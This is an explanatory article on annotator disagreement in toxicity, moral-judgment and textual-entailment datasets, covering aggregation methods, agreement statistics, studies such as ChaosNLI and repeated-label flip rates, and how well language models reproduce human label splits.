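# Annotator disagreement on toxicity, moral judgment and textual entailment, and whether these tasks have a single correct label

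## How human labels become "ground truth"

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that already have answers, and for most language tasks people supply those answers. A company that wants software to flag abusive comments collects thousands of comments, pays people to say which ones are abusive, and trains a model to give the same answers. These people are called annotators, each comment is an item, and each answer is a label. Because annotators differ, a project usually has several of them label each item and then merges their labels into one. This merging is called aggregation, and the resulting label is the gold label. Developers train the model on some of the gold labels and test it against the rest. When they report 90% accuracy, they mean that the model gave the gold label on nine out of ten items that were not used in training. The full set of gold labels is usually called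 "ground truth".

The term "ground truth" fits some questions better than others. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that "Does this image contain a bird?" has a single answer but doubts that "Is this comment toxic?" always does. Moral judgment and textual entailment raise the same doubt. Careful annotators keep disagreeing on all three tasks, and researchers dispute whether the labelling is at fault or some items have no single correct label.

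### The three tasks

To label toxicity, annotators read a comment and say whether it is rude, hateful or abusive. Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments from news sites, contains the line "haha you guys are a bunch of losers." About 89% of the annotators who saw it called it toxic. A majority vote therefore makes "toxic" the gold label, and roughly one annotator in nine counts as wrong. What annotators should look for varies a good deal between datasets. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful, abusive and offensive language. Of these, 71 use an earlier definition and 41 use a new one, while the survey found no definition for the remaining 23.

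In a moral-judgment task, annotators read a description of an action or situation and say whether it is acceptable or who is in the wrong. *Social Chemistry 101*, a dataset published by Maxwell Forbes and colleagues in 2020, pairs the example of wanting to call the police on one's neighbours with the norm that people should report crimes. An annotator who thinks first of that norm will probably approve, but someone who thinks neighbours should talk to each other before calling the police may not.

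Textual entailment, also called natural language inference, is the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini set up the first public competition on it and described it in the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005) of PASCAL, a European research network. One item pairs a text about a May 1993 gunfight at a Mexican airport that killed seven people, including Cardinal Juan Jesus Posadas Ocampo, with a sentence saying that the cardinal died in 1993. The gold label is "true". Later datasets mostly use three labels, for a second sentence that follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

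### What it means for a sentence to follow

The organisers noticed that even the seemingly easy example of the cardinal's death was uncertain, because he could have been badly wounded in 1993 and died of his wounds in 1994. They kept the label "true" because they had told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable, even if not certain.

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) explains that in formal logic, one statement entails another if the second is true in every possible world where the first is true. A single counterexample breaks the entailment. Under this standard, the definition settles the label and annotators don't need to vote. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tests language models on proofs in a stripped-down logical notation, and a program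 checks every step. But newspaper sentences aren't written in logical notation. The logical definition presupposes that words and constructions have meanings that someone could write down in full beforehand and apply in any context, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski observe that researchers in language technology have rarely, if ever, scored systems against it.

They instead use a working definition that Dagan and colleagues settled on in 2006. A text T entails a hypothesis H if a person reading T would typically infer that H is "most likely true". The definition assumes ordinary understanding of language and common background knowledge. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* still used it in 2011.

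Under this definition, whether H follows depends on what readers infer, so asking people is a sensible way to find out. But if six readers in ten infer H and four do not, the word "typically" does not settle what the label should be, a problem the logical definition does not have.

Linguists objected to the looseness almost at once. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, wanted the organisers to spell out which inferences count, and they proposed a classification based on what a writer's words commit the writer to:

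- Entailments proper hold by virtue of what the words mean. If Bill murdered John, Bill killed John.
- Conventional implicatures come along with a choice of words, even under negation. Someone who writes "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" has committed to Bush being right.
- Conversational implicatures rest on the assumption that a cooperative writer says as much as she knows. "Some soldiers were killed" suggests that not all of them were, though the writer can go on to take that back.

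Some inferences also depend on knowledge of the world. Zaenen and colleagues accepted that readers need some of it, such as the calendar and basic geography to follow a newspaper, but they wanted its limits written down. Their best evidence was a pair of items from the competition. One was labeled "true", although reaching that answer required knowing that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is a disease. The other asked whether "Smells Like Teen Spirit" is a song by Nirvana, after a text in which the band's singer alludes to "Teen Spirit", and was labeled "false". Background knowledge was apparently allowed for the first item but not the second. Zaenen and colleagues also disputed an item that treated hippos coming into conflict with people as equivalent to hippos attacking people.

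Christopher Manning replied in 2006 with the opposite view. According to Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, he opposed prescribing which inferences are permissible, argued that the task should feel natural to untrained annotators, and wanted systems to model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. His standard was whatever a human "would be happy to infer" from a text, which *Similarity between Units of Natural Language* (2022) describes as probably the loosest definition of the task.

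Dataset builders have mostly gone Manning's way. Light instructions are cheap, they work with crowds of untrained people, and the results resemble real reading. The price is that a project with light instructions has no written rule by which to call a dissenting annotator mistaken. All it has is the other annotators. (Researchers now distinguish descriptive instructions, which ask for the annotator's own view, from prescriptive ones, which ask the annotator to apply a rule.)

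### From several labels to one

The organisers of the 2005 competition made its labels look like settled facts by discarding about a third of the sentence pairs. The person who created each pair labelled it first, and a second annotator then labelled it without seeing the original context. The two agreed on about 80% of pairs, and the organisers discarded the rest. One organiser then read the remaining pairs and removed a further 13% of the original set as possibly controversial. The 1,367 pairs that were left became the gold standard. Competing systems mostly scored between 50% and 60% on them, where guessing would have scored 50%.

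Other research groups later labelled portions of the data and matched the gold labels on 91% to 96% of pairs. This agreement is better evidence that the filter worked than that entailment has clear answers, because the filter had already removed the pairs on which two people differed. Even so, the items that Zaenen and colleagues criticized had passed the filter.

Most creators of toxicity datasets keep the items their annotators disagree on. Wang and colleagues counted nine datasets whose creators discarded these items, compared with 48 that used a simple majority vote, 27 that brought in extra annotators, and eight in which the annotators met to discuss the disagreement. Few annotators vote on each item. When an item goes to only part of a larger pool, usually two annotators label it, and at most five.

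All these procedures are based on the assumption that each item has one true answer, that individual labels are noisy measurements of it, and that combining enough labels reveals it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski state this assumption for entailment.

### How much agreement is a lot

Before trusting a set of labels, researchers usually report how far the annotators agreed. The raw percentage can mislead badly when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 5% of comments as toxic, and they agree on 92% of all comments. Out of 1,000 comments, their labels must fall like this:

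| | Annotator B: toxic | Annotator B: clean |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: toxic | 10 | 40 |
| Annotator A: clean | 40 | 910 |

A finds 50 comments toxic, and B agrees on only ten of them. Nearly all their agreement comes from comments that nobody would object to. If B had marked every comment clean, the two would have agreed on 95% of all the comments.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much better the annotators did than two people handing out the same numbers of labels at random. Both would say "toxic" by chance 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time, and both would say "clean" 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the time, so chance agreement is 0.905. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

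kappa = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The PASCAL annotators agreed on 80% of pairs. Their two labels were about equally common, so chance agreement was near 0.5 and kappa came to 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha, the other widely used coefficient, also corrects for chance agreement. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and on graded scales it can count two ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than two that are far apart.

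A low kappa alone doesn't show that annotators were careless, though it is often taken that way. Two annotators with firm but quite different ideas of rudeness could produce the table above, and so could two people who were barely reading.

### What a vote throws away

Datasets can preserve disagreement by using soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each answer. If six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic, its soft label is 60% toxic and 40% clean. A majority vote would label it "toxic", the same as a comment that all ten called toxic.

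Entropy puts a number on how divided the annotators were. For each answer, one multiplies its share by the base-2 logarithm of that share, then adds up the results and reverses the sign. For the 60/40 comment:

entropy = −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits

With two possible labels, entropy runs from 0 bits, when all annotators agree, to 1 bit, when they split evenly. A 60/40 split is close to the maximum, and a 90/10 split gives about 0.47 bits.

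Small panels make the loss worse. If 60% of a project's potential annotators would call a comment toxic, a random panel of five will return a majority for "clean" about 32% of the time. The gold label for such a comment depends heavily on which annotators were drawn, and a developer who sees only the gold label cannot distinguish it from one that any panel would have given.

### The Dawid–Skene model

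A vote also gives every annotator equal weight, which is a poor idea if one of them is clicking at random. The standard remedy is a statistical model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, for cases in which several clinicians had recorded different answers about the same patient. The model contains one hidden true label for each item and a set of error rates for each annotator: how often that person calls a clean comment toxic, and how often a toxic one clean. Neither the true labels nor the error rates are visible, so the procedure estimates them in turn:

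1. Take the vote shares as a first guess at the true labels.
2. Treating that guess as correct, work out each annotator's error rates and how common each true label is.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how probable each true label is for each item, so that reliable annotators count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop moving.

The probability that an item's true label is k, given everyone's labels, is proportional to p(k) × e₁(k) × e₂(k) × …, where p(k) is how common label k is and eᵢ(k) is the probability that annotator i would give the label they gave if the true label were k. This works well against random clicking, because someone whose labels bear no relation to the truth is about equally likely to give them whatever the true label is, so their factor hardly affects the result.

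The model handles principled dissent less well. Suppose ten annotators label 100 comments. All ten call 20 comments toxic and another 60 clean. On the last 20, the same three annotators say "toxic" and the other seven say "clean". The model infers that those 20 are clean, which brings the total of clean comments to 80. Because the three dissenters called 20 of these 80 toxic, the model assigns each of them a false-positive rate of 25%, and it assigns the other seven no errors.

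If the 20 disputed comments were really toxic, the three annotators would have made no errors and the seven would have missed half of the 40 toxic comments. The model accepts the majority's version because it implies 60 wrong labels, while the alternative implies 140. That choice is reasonable if somebody has to be wrong. But the three might instead hold a stricter standard of civility, which they apply consistently and would defend if asked. The data would then be the same, and so would the output, because the model assumes each comment has one true label and treats every departure from it as an error.

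The model also assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed, and the example suggests that they don't. If three people each wrongly flagged a quarter of 80 clean comments independently, all three would flag the same comment only about once (80 × 0.25³ = 1.25), but these three did so 20 times. A researcher who checked would learn that the dissenters have something in common, but not whether they share a standard or a misunderstanding.

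*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption that each item has one truth for all annotators. It gives each annotator a personal truth for each item, μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where μⱼ is the reading that the population shares and δᵢⱼ is annotator i's stable departure from it. A separate term covers fatigue and distraction, which change from one occasion to the next. Most datasets have only one label per person per item, so researchers using them can't distinguish a settled personal view from a moment's inattention.

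### Five reasons to disagree

Plank uses "human label variation" for disagreement in which more than one label is defensible, and reserves "error" for things like lapses of attention. To tell whether a split between annotators is variation or error, one has to know what caused it, and there are at least five possible causes.

- A slip is a label that the annotator would not repeat or defend. They misread a "not", or pressed the wrong key at the end of a long afternoon. Asked again next week, they would probably answer differently.
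- Unclear instructions leave annotators answering different questions. The entailment organisers asked for "common background knowledge" without drawing its boundary, and an annotator who counts rock music as common knowledge is doing a slightly different task from one who does not. A better rule ought to bring the two together.
- Unequal knowledge can divide people who understand the question in the same way. In an illustration from Chew and colleagues, an annotator with medical expertise correctly marks as true a claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures, and another annotator marks it false both times. Here there is a fact of the matter, and one of them lacks it.
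- Ambiguity belongs to the item, which allows more than one reasonable reading. Chew and colleagues give the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where the grammar leaves it open whether the bird talks or the cage does. Sarcasm without its context has the same effect on toxicity labels.
- A difference of standard remains when two annotators read an item alike and draw the line in different places. Both take "You're being ridiculous" to mean the same thing; one finds it offensive every time and the other never does. Neither a second look nor more information would be expected to move them.

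Slips are very unlikely to explain the three dissenters in the Dawid–Skene example, because three people would not all slip on the same 20 comments. Any of the other four causes could explain them.

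## Collecting many labels per item: textual entailment

A handful of labels per item can hide a lot of disagreement. Suppose that 70% of the people a project might recruit would say that one sentence follows from another, and 30% would say that it doesn't. Three random annotators will all give the same answer 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and five will do so 17% of the time. A hundred annotators will nearly always come within nine percentage points of the true split. Two research groups have paid for dozens of labels per item on textual entailment. Their data show fairly clearly that many splits recur when new people label the same items, but it is harder to tell from the data why people disagree.

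### Fifty annotators and a slider

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets. One is SNLI, in which the first sentence of each pair is a photo caption. Another is MNLI, which draws on letters, fiction, telephone conversations and other kinds of text. The other three cover newswire, common-sense inferences and particular linguistic constructions.

Fifty people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, rated each pair by moving a slider to show how likely the second sentence was, given the first: far left if it was definitely false, far right if it was definitely true, and the middle if the first sentence left the matter open. The slider recorded a number from −50 to 50, which the annotators didn't see. The instructions were a few lines long and included three examples based on a woman on a beach with her feet in the water. She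 is definitely outside, she is definitely not in her living room, and she might or might not have brown hair.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then removed 14 people whose answers correlated poorly with everyone else's, 37 people who had fewer than 15 usable answers, and any pair with fewer than 15 labels remaining. That left 496 pairs with an average of 39 labels each. The researchers also rescaled each person's answers within each batch of 20 to a common mean and spread, because some people use the whole slider while others stay near the middle.

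Their test starts from the assumption behind aggregation. If it holds, the answers to a pair should form a single bell curve, wide for hard pairs and narrow for easy ones. If people hold two different views, a mixture of bell curves should describe the answers better:

f(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁²) + w₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂²) + …

Each N is a bell curve with its own centre μ and width σ, and the weights w add up to 1. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten labels at random and fitted both descriptions to the rest. The fitting also determined how many curves the mixture needed. They then calculated how probable the ten held-out labels were under each description. Comparing the descriptions on the labels used for fitting would have unfairly favoured the mixture, because it can also fit chance variation in those labels.

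For most pairs, the procedure fitted a single curve, so one value described the answers well enough. For about 20% of pairs, it gave a second curve a weight above 0.2, and it rarely needed a third. Where the single curve and the mixture differed, the mixture nearly always predicted the unseen labels better.

In one sentence pair, annotators disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful. In another, they disagreed about whether something a person "confesses" has to be true. Strict enough rules, of the kind Zaenen and colleagues wanted, could settle both questions, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski think they would make the task unnatural.

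One objection is that isolated sentences give annotators too little context, so each fills the gap differently, and they might agree if they knew more. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia and replaced one word in each with a related one, such as its opposite or a more general term. Some annotators saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw the original sentence inside its full paragraph.

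People disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their rescaled answers was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. When people saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking", they mostly agreed that the first neither implies nor excludes the second. With a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group's answers moved toward contradiction, while a smaller group's stayed near the middle.

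Paragraphs also take more effort to read, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski warn that this could raise the variance even if nobody's interpretation changed. They put more trust in a second measure, which is how much better the mixture predicted unseen labels than the single curve did. This advantage rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, but barely changed for paragraphs, at 0.22. The increase from words to sentences looks like people coming to hold different views, while the extra spread for paragraphs could be mostly fatigue. The experiment, which they call exploratory, doesn't support the idea that more context increases agreement.

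### Slips, misreadings and the end of the slider

Two separate peaks are strong evidence against random mistakes, because independent mistakes would scatter rather than cluster around the same wrong value. But the test counted curves, and a second curve doesn't always produce a second peak.

Because the slider stops at 50, answers from annotators who are sure that the second sentence is true pile up at that end, with a tail running back toward the middle. Even if everyone holds the same view, a narrow bell curve over the pile plus a wide one over the tail fits these answers better than a single symmetrical curve, on unseen labels too. Careless answers scattered along the slider would have a similar effect, and rescaling doesn't remove the lopsidedness. Some of the 20% of pairs may therefore have only one peak, in a shape that a single bell curve fits badly, though the examples that Pavlick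 and Kwiatkowski print have two clear peaks.

Even where there really are two peaks, a shared misunderstanding could explain one of them. The filter would probably have caught anyone who misread the whole task, because they would have agreed poorly with the others, but a misreading that affects only some pairs would get through. For example, the instructions told annotators to assume that the first sentence was true, and some may have also assumed that whatever a character in that sentence confesses is true.

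A stable split can also come from something readers overlook. Elazar, Basmov and colleagues (2020), in *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing*, studied sentences that leave an action unsaid, such as "I started a new book", where the reader has to supply "reading" or "writing". They made 76 pairs in which the second sentence spelled out the action, and three annotators labelled each pair. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was only 0.24, compared with 0.61 to 0.7 in earlier entailment projects.

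In one pair from Elazar and colleagues, annotators judged whether a young man who "finished his case" had finished pleading it, and between them they chose all three labels. Readers who think of a court case say that the second sentence follows from the first, while those who picture the man packing a briefcase say that the two contradict each other. Readers who think of both meanings say "neutral", which Elazar and colleagues regard as arguably the correct answer. In their view, people settle on one meaning and then find it hard to imagine another, so a split in this dataset doesn't mean that several labels are right.

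The researchers labelled some of the pairs themselves and agreed with each other roughly as little as the crowd did, so the claim that one label is typically correct needs more defence than they give it. Still, the briefcase reader might well switch to "neutral" on hearing about the courtroom, and counting labels would not reveal this. Annotators' explanations could reveal it, and later datasets such as VariErr collect them.

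### A hundred labels per item

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) doubled the number of annotators per item and went back to the usual three labels. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. Of these items, 1,514 come from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI. The other 1,532 come from a related task in which annotators choose the more likely of two explanations for how one situation led to another.

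Researchers usually screen annotators by how often they agree with others, but in a study of disagreement this would remove the dissenters. Nie and colleagues tested people only on items with near-unanimous answers. They collected 50 labels for each item in a separate set and kept the items on which more than 95% of people gave the same answer. New annotators had to get five of these right before they could start, and about 40% failed on the entailment items. Those who passed practised on ten to twelve more. After that, about one item in ten was a check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% or who missed four in a row.

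The annotators who remained understood the task and were paying attention most of the time, but their accuracy on the undisputed items levelled off at around 92%, which suggests that about one label in twelve is a slip. One caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the second sentence says that she is listening to music. The original five annotators had labelled this "entailment" by three votes to two, but of the new hundred, 93 chose "neutral" and seven chose "entailment", which is about as many as slips would produce. Another caption describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the second sentence says that the person is falling to safety with it. The hundred annotators split 50/50 between "entailment" and "neutral", which slips at that rate can't explain.

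In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy was 0.31, lower than the 0.80 average for the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. A 92/8 split has an entropy of about 0.40 bits, so labeling slips could account for most or all of the disagreement on the pilot items.

With a hundred labels per item, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. Nie and colleagues had deliberately picked items on which only three of the original five annotators backed the majority label, so these figures don't describe the datasets as a whole, though people sometimes quote them that way. The items came from development sets of about 10,000 items each, which researchers use to check a model while they build it. As a share of the full development sets, the changes are 3.8% for SNLI and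 5.1% for MNLI. These are minimums, because the researchers did not relabel the items with 4–1 and 5–0 votes, apart from the pilot.

To find out whether the splits would come back, Nie and colleagues needed a way to compare two sets of label shares. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance. Write p and q for the two lists of shares and m for their average, (p + q)/2. The calculation first measures how far each list lies from m, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

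KL(p‖m) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

It then averages the two results and takes the square root:

JSD(p, q) = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m))

The distance is 0 when the two groups have identical label shares and 1 when they have no label in common. It is about 0.56 between a unanimous group and one that splits evenly over two labels.

A second group of 100 new annotators then labelled 200 items from each part of the dataset. The average distance between the two groups was 0.061 on SNLI and 0.070 on MNLI, which is about as close as two groups of this size could be expected to get. For example, if a population splits 60/40, one group of 100 may well split 60/40 and another 67/33, a distance of 0.06.

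The splits are therefore a stable feature of this population of annotators. However, both groups came from the same marketplace and read the same instructions, so they would share any misunderstanding the instructions caused. The groups also matched more closely on the share of votes each label received than on which label won. Their majority labels agreed on 94% of SNLI items but only 86% of MNLI items, so even a hundred votes are not enough to settle the gold label when the vote is close.

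### Language models on the same items

A model that predicts entailment usually gives each label a probability, which can be compared with the human shares. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that the probabilities from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, did not resemble the human shares, even on pairs where BERT's top label was right. Nie and colleagues tested nine models of that generation. On the MNLI items, all nine were slightly further from the human shares (a distance of 0.31 at best) than a baseline that gives every label a probability of one third (0.30). On the SNLI items, the best model's distance was 0.22.

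The models' accuracy against the majority label closely tracked human agreement, falling from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Most of the mistakes that 2020 models still made on these benchmarks were on items that people disagreed about, and Nie and colleagues doubted that it was useful to keep reducing those mistakes.

Larger models have narrowed the gap without closing it. *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?* (2023) reports a distance of 0.27 on the MNLI items for Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model trained to follow instructions. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six models from Meta and the French company Mistral. They found that the distance shrank as models grew, which it had not done in 2020, but was still well above the distance between two groups of people. They also read 40 MNLI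 items that the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, had supposedly got wrong. All of them left some room for interpretation, and on one item 31 of the 100 human annotators had given the model's answer.

The table shows how often the models in three recent studies agreed with the majority of ChaosNLI's hundred annotators. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven openly available models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared nine models from seven families. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3.

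| | SNLI items | MNLI items |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, the most accurate model of 2020 (Nie and colleagues) | 79% | 64% |
| Seven reasoning models (Chen and colleagues) | 75–78% | 61–69% |
| Best of nine models (Kohli) | 84% | 72% |
| Best of 32 models (Li and colleagues) | 85% | 72% |
| A second group of 100 people (Nie and colleagues) | 94% | 86% |

These gains are small for six years of progress in language models. The comparison is a little unfair to the newer models, which worked from a short prompt, while the 2020 models had trained on more than 900,000 SNLI and MNLI pairs and had learned how annotators of such pairs tend to answer. The samples of items also differ between studies.

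A score of 72% may not be bad, since a single person would not always match the majority either. Li and colleagues report figures that let us estimate how often one would. If the shares of the human labels on an item are h₁, h₂ and h₃, the largest share is the chance that a random annotator agrees with the majority. It is at least h₁² + h₂² + h₃² and at most the square root of that sum. The sum averages about 0.55 on their MNLI items and 0.66 on their SNLI items, so a random annotator would agree with the majority between 55% and 74% of the time on MNLI, and between 66% and 81% on SNLI. The 32 models averaged 66% on MNLI and 81% on SNLI. On SNLI, at least, the average model matches the majority label about as often as a typical annotator does, or more often.

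The models do not reproduce the spread of human opinion well. Li and colleagues took one label per item from each of the 32 models and compared the share of each label with its share among humans. If one random human label has an average squared error of J, the average of n independent labels has an error of J/n. On the MNLI items, J is about 0.45 and the models' combined error was 0.197, so the 32 models together described the human split about as well as 2.3 random people would (0.45 / 0.197). On SNLI, they matched 3.75 people. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because the MNLI figure levels off at around 2.4.

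But the models make the same mistakes. All 32 missed the majority label on 38 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Kohli's nine models all missed it on 51 items, and even when all nine agreed, they matched the human majority only 91% of the time. Half of the confusions on those 51 items came from models answering "contradiction" too readily. The models may be applying a different standard for contradiction than most people do, but the counts alone aren't enough to show this.

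Written reasoning helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues found that it moved models' probabilities closer to the human shares in nearly every case. They then gave one model's written reasoning to another model. On the MNLI items, the text of the reasoning accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy, but the model reading it accounted for 83% of the variation in distance from the human shares. Reasoning of this kind mainly determines which label ranks first and does little to set the relative weights of the others. Some developers now train models directly on the human shares, as in *SHALA-LLM* (2026).

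### Replacing the caption with the photograph

SNLI provides another way to test whether missing information causes the disagreement. Its first sentences are photo captions, so researchers can replace a caption with its photograph and keep the second sentence. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) did this in *In the Eye of the Beholder* for 225 items labelled neutral in SNLI. The same five annotators judged both versions of an item, always starting with the caption. Each time, they gave a label, an explanation and a confidence score from 1 to 6.

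Annotators did not disagree less on average when they saw photographs instead of captions, even though a photograph contains much that a caption leaves out. Mean entropy was 0.47 with captions and 0.54 with photographs, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.15. Among individual items, disagreement fell on 63 and rose on 85. On another 22, the amount of disagreement stayed the same but the labels involved changed. Riedler and colleagues count these 170 items, 75.6% of the total, as cases where the disagreement changed.

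People were fairly confident even when they disagreed. Average confidence was about 5.4 on unanimous items and about 4.7 on items that split three to two, with little difference between captions and photographs. We would expect confident disagreement if items were ambiguous or people applied different standards, though people who have misread something can be confident too. People also sometimes gave the same label both times but a different reason for it, as in 157 of the 850 pairs of explanations from the 170 items.

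Riedler and colleagues tested the same items on 13 models that accept images. The best model scored 91% with captions, but none scored above 62% with photographs. The models were particularly poor at detecting when a picture contradicted the sentence.

The choice of items probably favoured a rise in disagreement. People can easily agree that an item is neutral when the caption doesn't settle whether the statement is true. If a caption doesn't mention the weather, "it is raining" is plainly neutral, but people shown a photograph of a grey street have to decide whether it is raining. With captions, annotators already agreed unanimously on 105 of the 225 items, so disagreement on those could only increase. The study is also small, and most of its annotators were not native speakers of English. Three of its authors were also annotators, although the main results held without their labels.

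No one labeled the same caption twice, either. With five labels per item, one lapse of attention can turn a unanimous item into a four-to-one split. Some of the 170 changes would presumably have appeared if the same people had judged the same captions again a week later.

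## Asking the same annotator twice

When each annotator labels an item only once, a slip and a settled opinion look the same. Suppose six of ten people call a comment toxic. Six may firmly think it toxic and four firmly think it clean, in which case all ten would give the same answers next week. Or all ten may be unsure, each with a 60% chance of saying "toxic" on any given day. Even a very large panel would not show which is true. The splits that Nie and colleagues found reappeared when another hundred people labelled the same items, but this would happen in either case.

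Asking the same people again distinguishes the two cases. The firm annotators would never change their answers, while the unsure ones would change theirs 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), as often as two different annotators would disagree about the comment. Real annotators fall somewhere between the two cases. We can estimate roughly where from their self-consistency, which is how often they give the same item the same label again.

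### Estimating the flip rate

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used repeated labels in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* to estimate how much disagreement would remain if everyone gave their usual answer. They call this answer the primary label and define it as the one a person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times, attentively and without remembering their earlier answers. The flip rate, p, is the chance that a single label differs from that person's primary label.

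Nobody can observe a flip directly, because the primary label is hypothetical. But people who label an item twice sometimes contradict themselves. With two possible labels, they give the same answer twice if neither answer is a flip, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both are, which has probability p². The self-disagreement rate r is therefore

r = 1 − [(1 − p)² + p²] = 2p − 2p²

and solving for p gives

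p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues applied this to labels that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had collected on the Civil Comments data. Between four and ten people had labelled each of 1.8 million comments, and 100,696 of the labels were repeats. Few people had seen the same comment more than twice, so they couldn't estimate a flip rate for each person and comment. They sorted the comments into 20 bands by how the labels split, and estimated one flip rate per band.

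In the band where 55% to 60% of labels were "toxic", people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p = (1 − √(1 − 0.582)) / 2 ≈ 0.177. Two different people would disagree about these comments nearly half the time. Much, but far from all, of the disagreement in this band is therefore stable.

The flip rate also allows a correction. Let s be the observed share of "toxic" labels and s* the share of people whose primary label is "toxic". The observed "toxic" labels come from people who usually say "toxic" and didn't flip, and from people who usually say "clean" and did:

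s = s*(1 − p) + (1 − s*)p

s* = (s − p) / (1 − 2p)

For a comment with six "toxic" labels and four "clean" ones, s* = (0.6 − 0.177) / (1 − 0.354) ≈ 0.65. The corrected 65/35 split is only a little less contested than the original 60/40. Gordon and colleagues print 54% and 28% for this example, which doesn't match their formula. These figures seem to be shares of all labels: 54% are "toxic" labels from people who usually say "toxic", 28% are "clean" labels from people who usually say "clean", and the other 18% are flips. Without the flips, the split is again about 65/35.

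If the flip rate is higher than the minority's share, the formula gives a negative number. The researchers replace it with zero, so the item counts as unanimous.

### Scoring a classifier against individuals

The average flip rate across the toxicity data was 0.122. Gordon and colleagues drew ten primary labels per comment from the corrected shares and scored classifiers against these instead of the gold label. One measure was ROC AUC, which a public competition on this dataset had used. It is the chance that, for a "toxic" label and a "clean" label picked at random, the classifier gave a higher toxicity score to the comment with the "toxic" label, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

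A classifier that always predicts the majority label scores 1 against gold labels, because the gold labels are the majority labels. It scored 0.734 against individual annotators' primary labels. A trained model that followed a popular design from the competition scored 0.973 against gold labels and 0.726 against primary labels.

Most of the loss comes from people who find a comment toxic when the majority doesn't. When the majority called a comment toxic, 77% of individual primary labels agreed, but only 49% of all "toxic" primary labels were on comments that the majority called toxic.

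Gordon and colleagues describe the majority predictor's performance as the highest that any classifier could reach. This is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks comments. The majority predictor gives the same score to a comment that six people in ten find toxic and one that all ten do. A classifier that ranked the first below the second could reach an ROC AUC above 0.734.

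For four other tasks, the researchers report how often the majority label matches individuals' labels, before and after the correction:

| Task | All individual labels | Primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Which sense of a word a sentence uses | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| What a small photograph shows | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| How adult a web page is | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| How credible an article is | 49.1% | 62.6% |

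The word-sense labels needed almost no correction. On adult content, annotators often disagreed with each other but seldom changed their own answers when asked again (the flip rate was 0.054), so the correction barely changed the score. Accidental errors therefore can't explain much of the disagreement about adult content.

The credibility figure is less certain because that dataset had no repeated labels. Neither did the word-sense and photograph datasets. For all three, Gordon and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's labels from those of similar annotators and counted its errors as flips. When they tried this method on the toxicity data, the flip rate rose from 0.122 to 0.163 and the majority predictor's ROC AUC rose from 0.734 to 0.806.

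### How far to trust the correction

The toxicity data allowed a partial check of the method. In 2,662 cases, someone had labelled the same comment at least three times, so their most common answer could stand in for their primary label. People gave a different answer 10.1% of the time, and the method, which hadn't used these cases, estimated 11.2%. Correcting a single label from each person moved the majority predictor's accuracy 27.4% closer to its accuracy against people's most common answers, and its ROC AUC 35.5% closer, so most of the gap remained on both measures.

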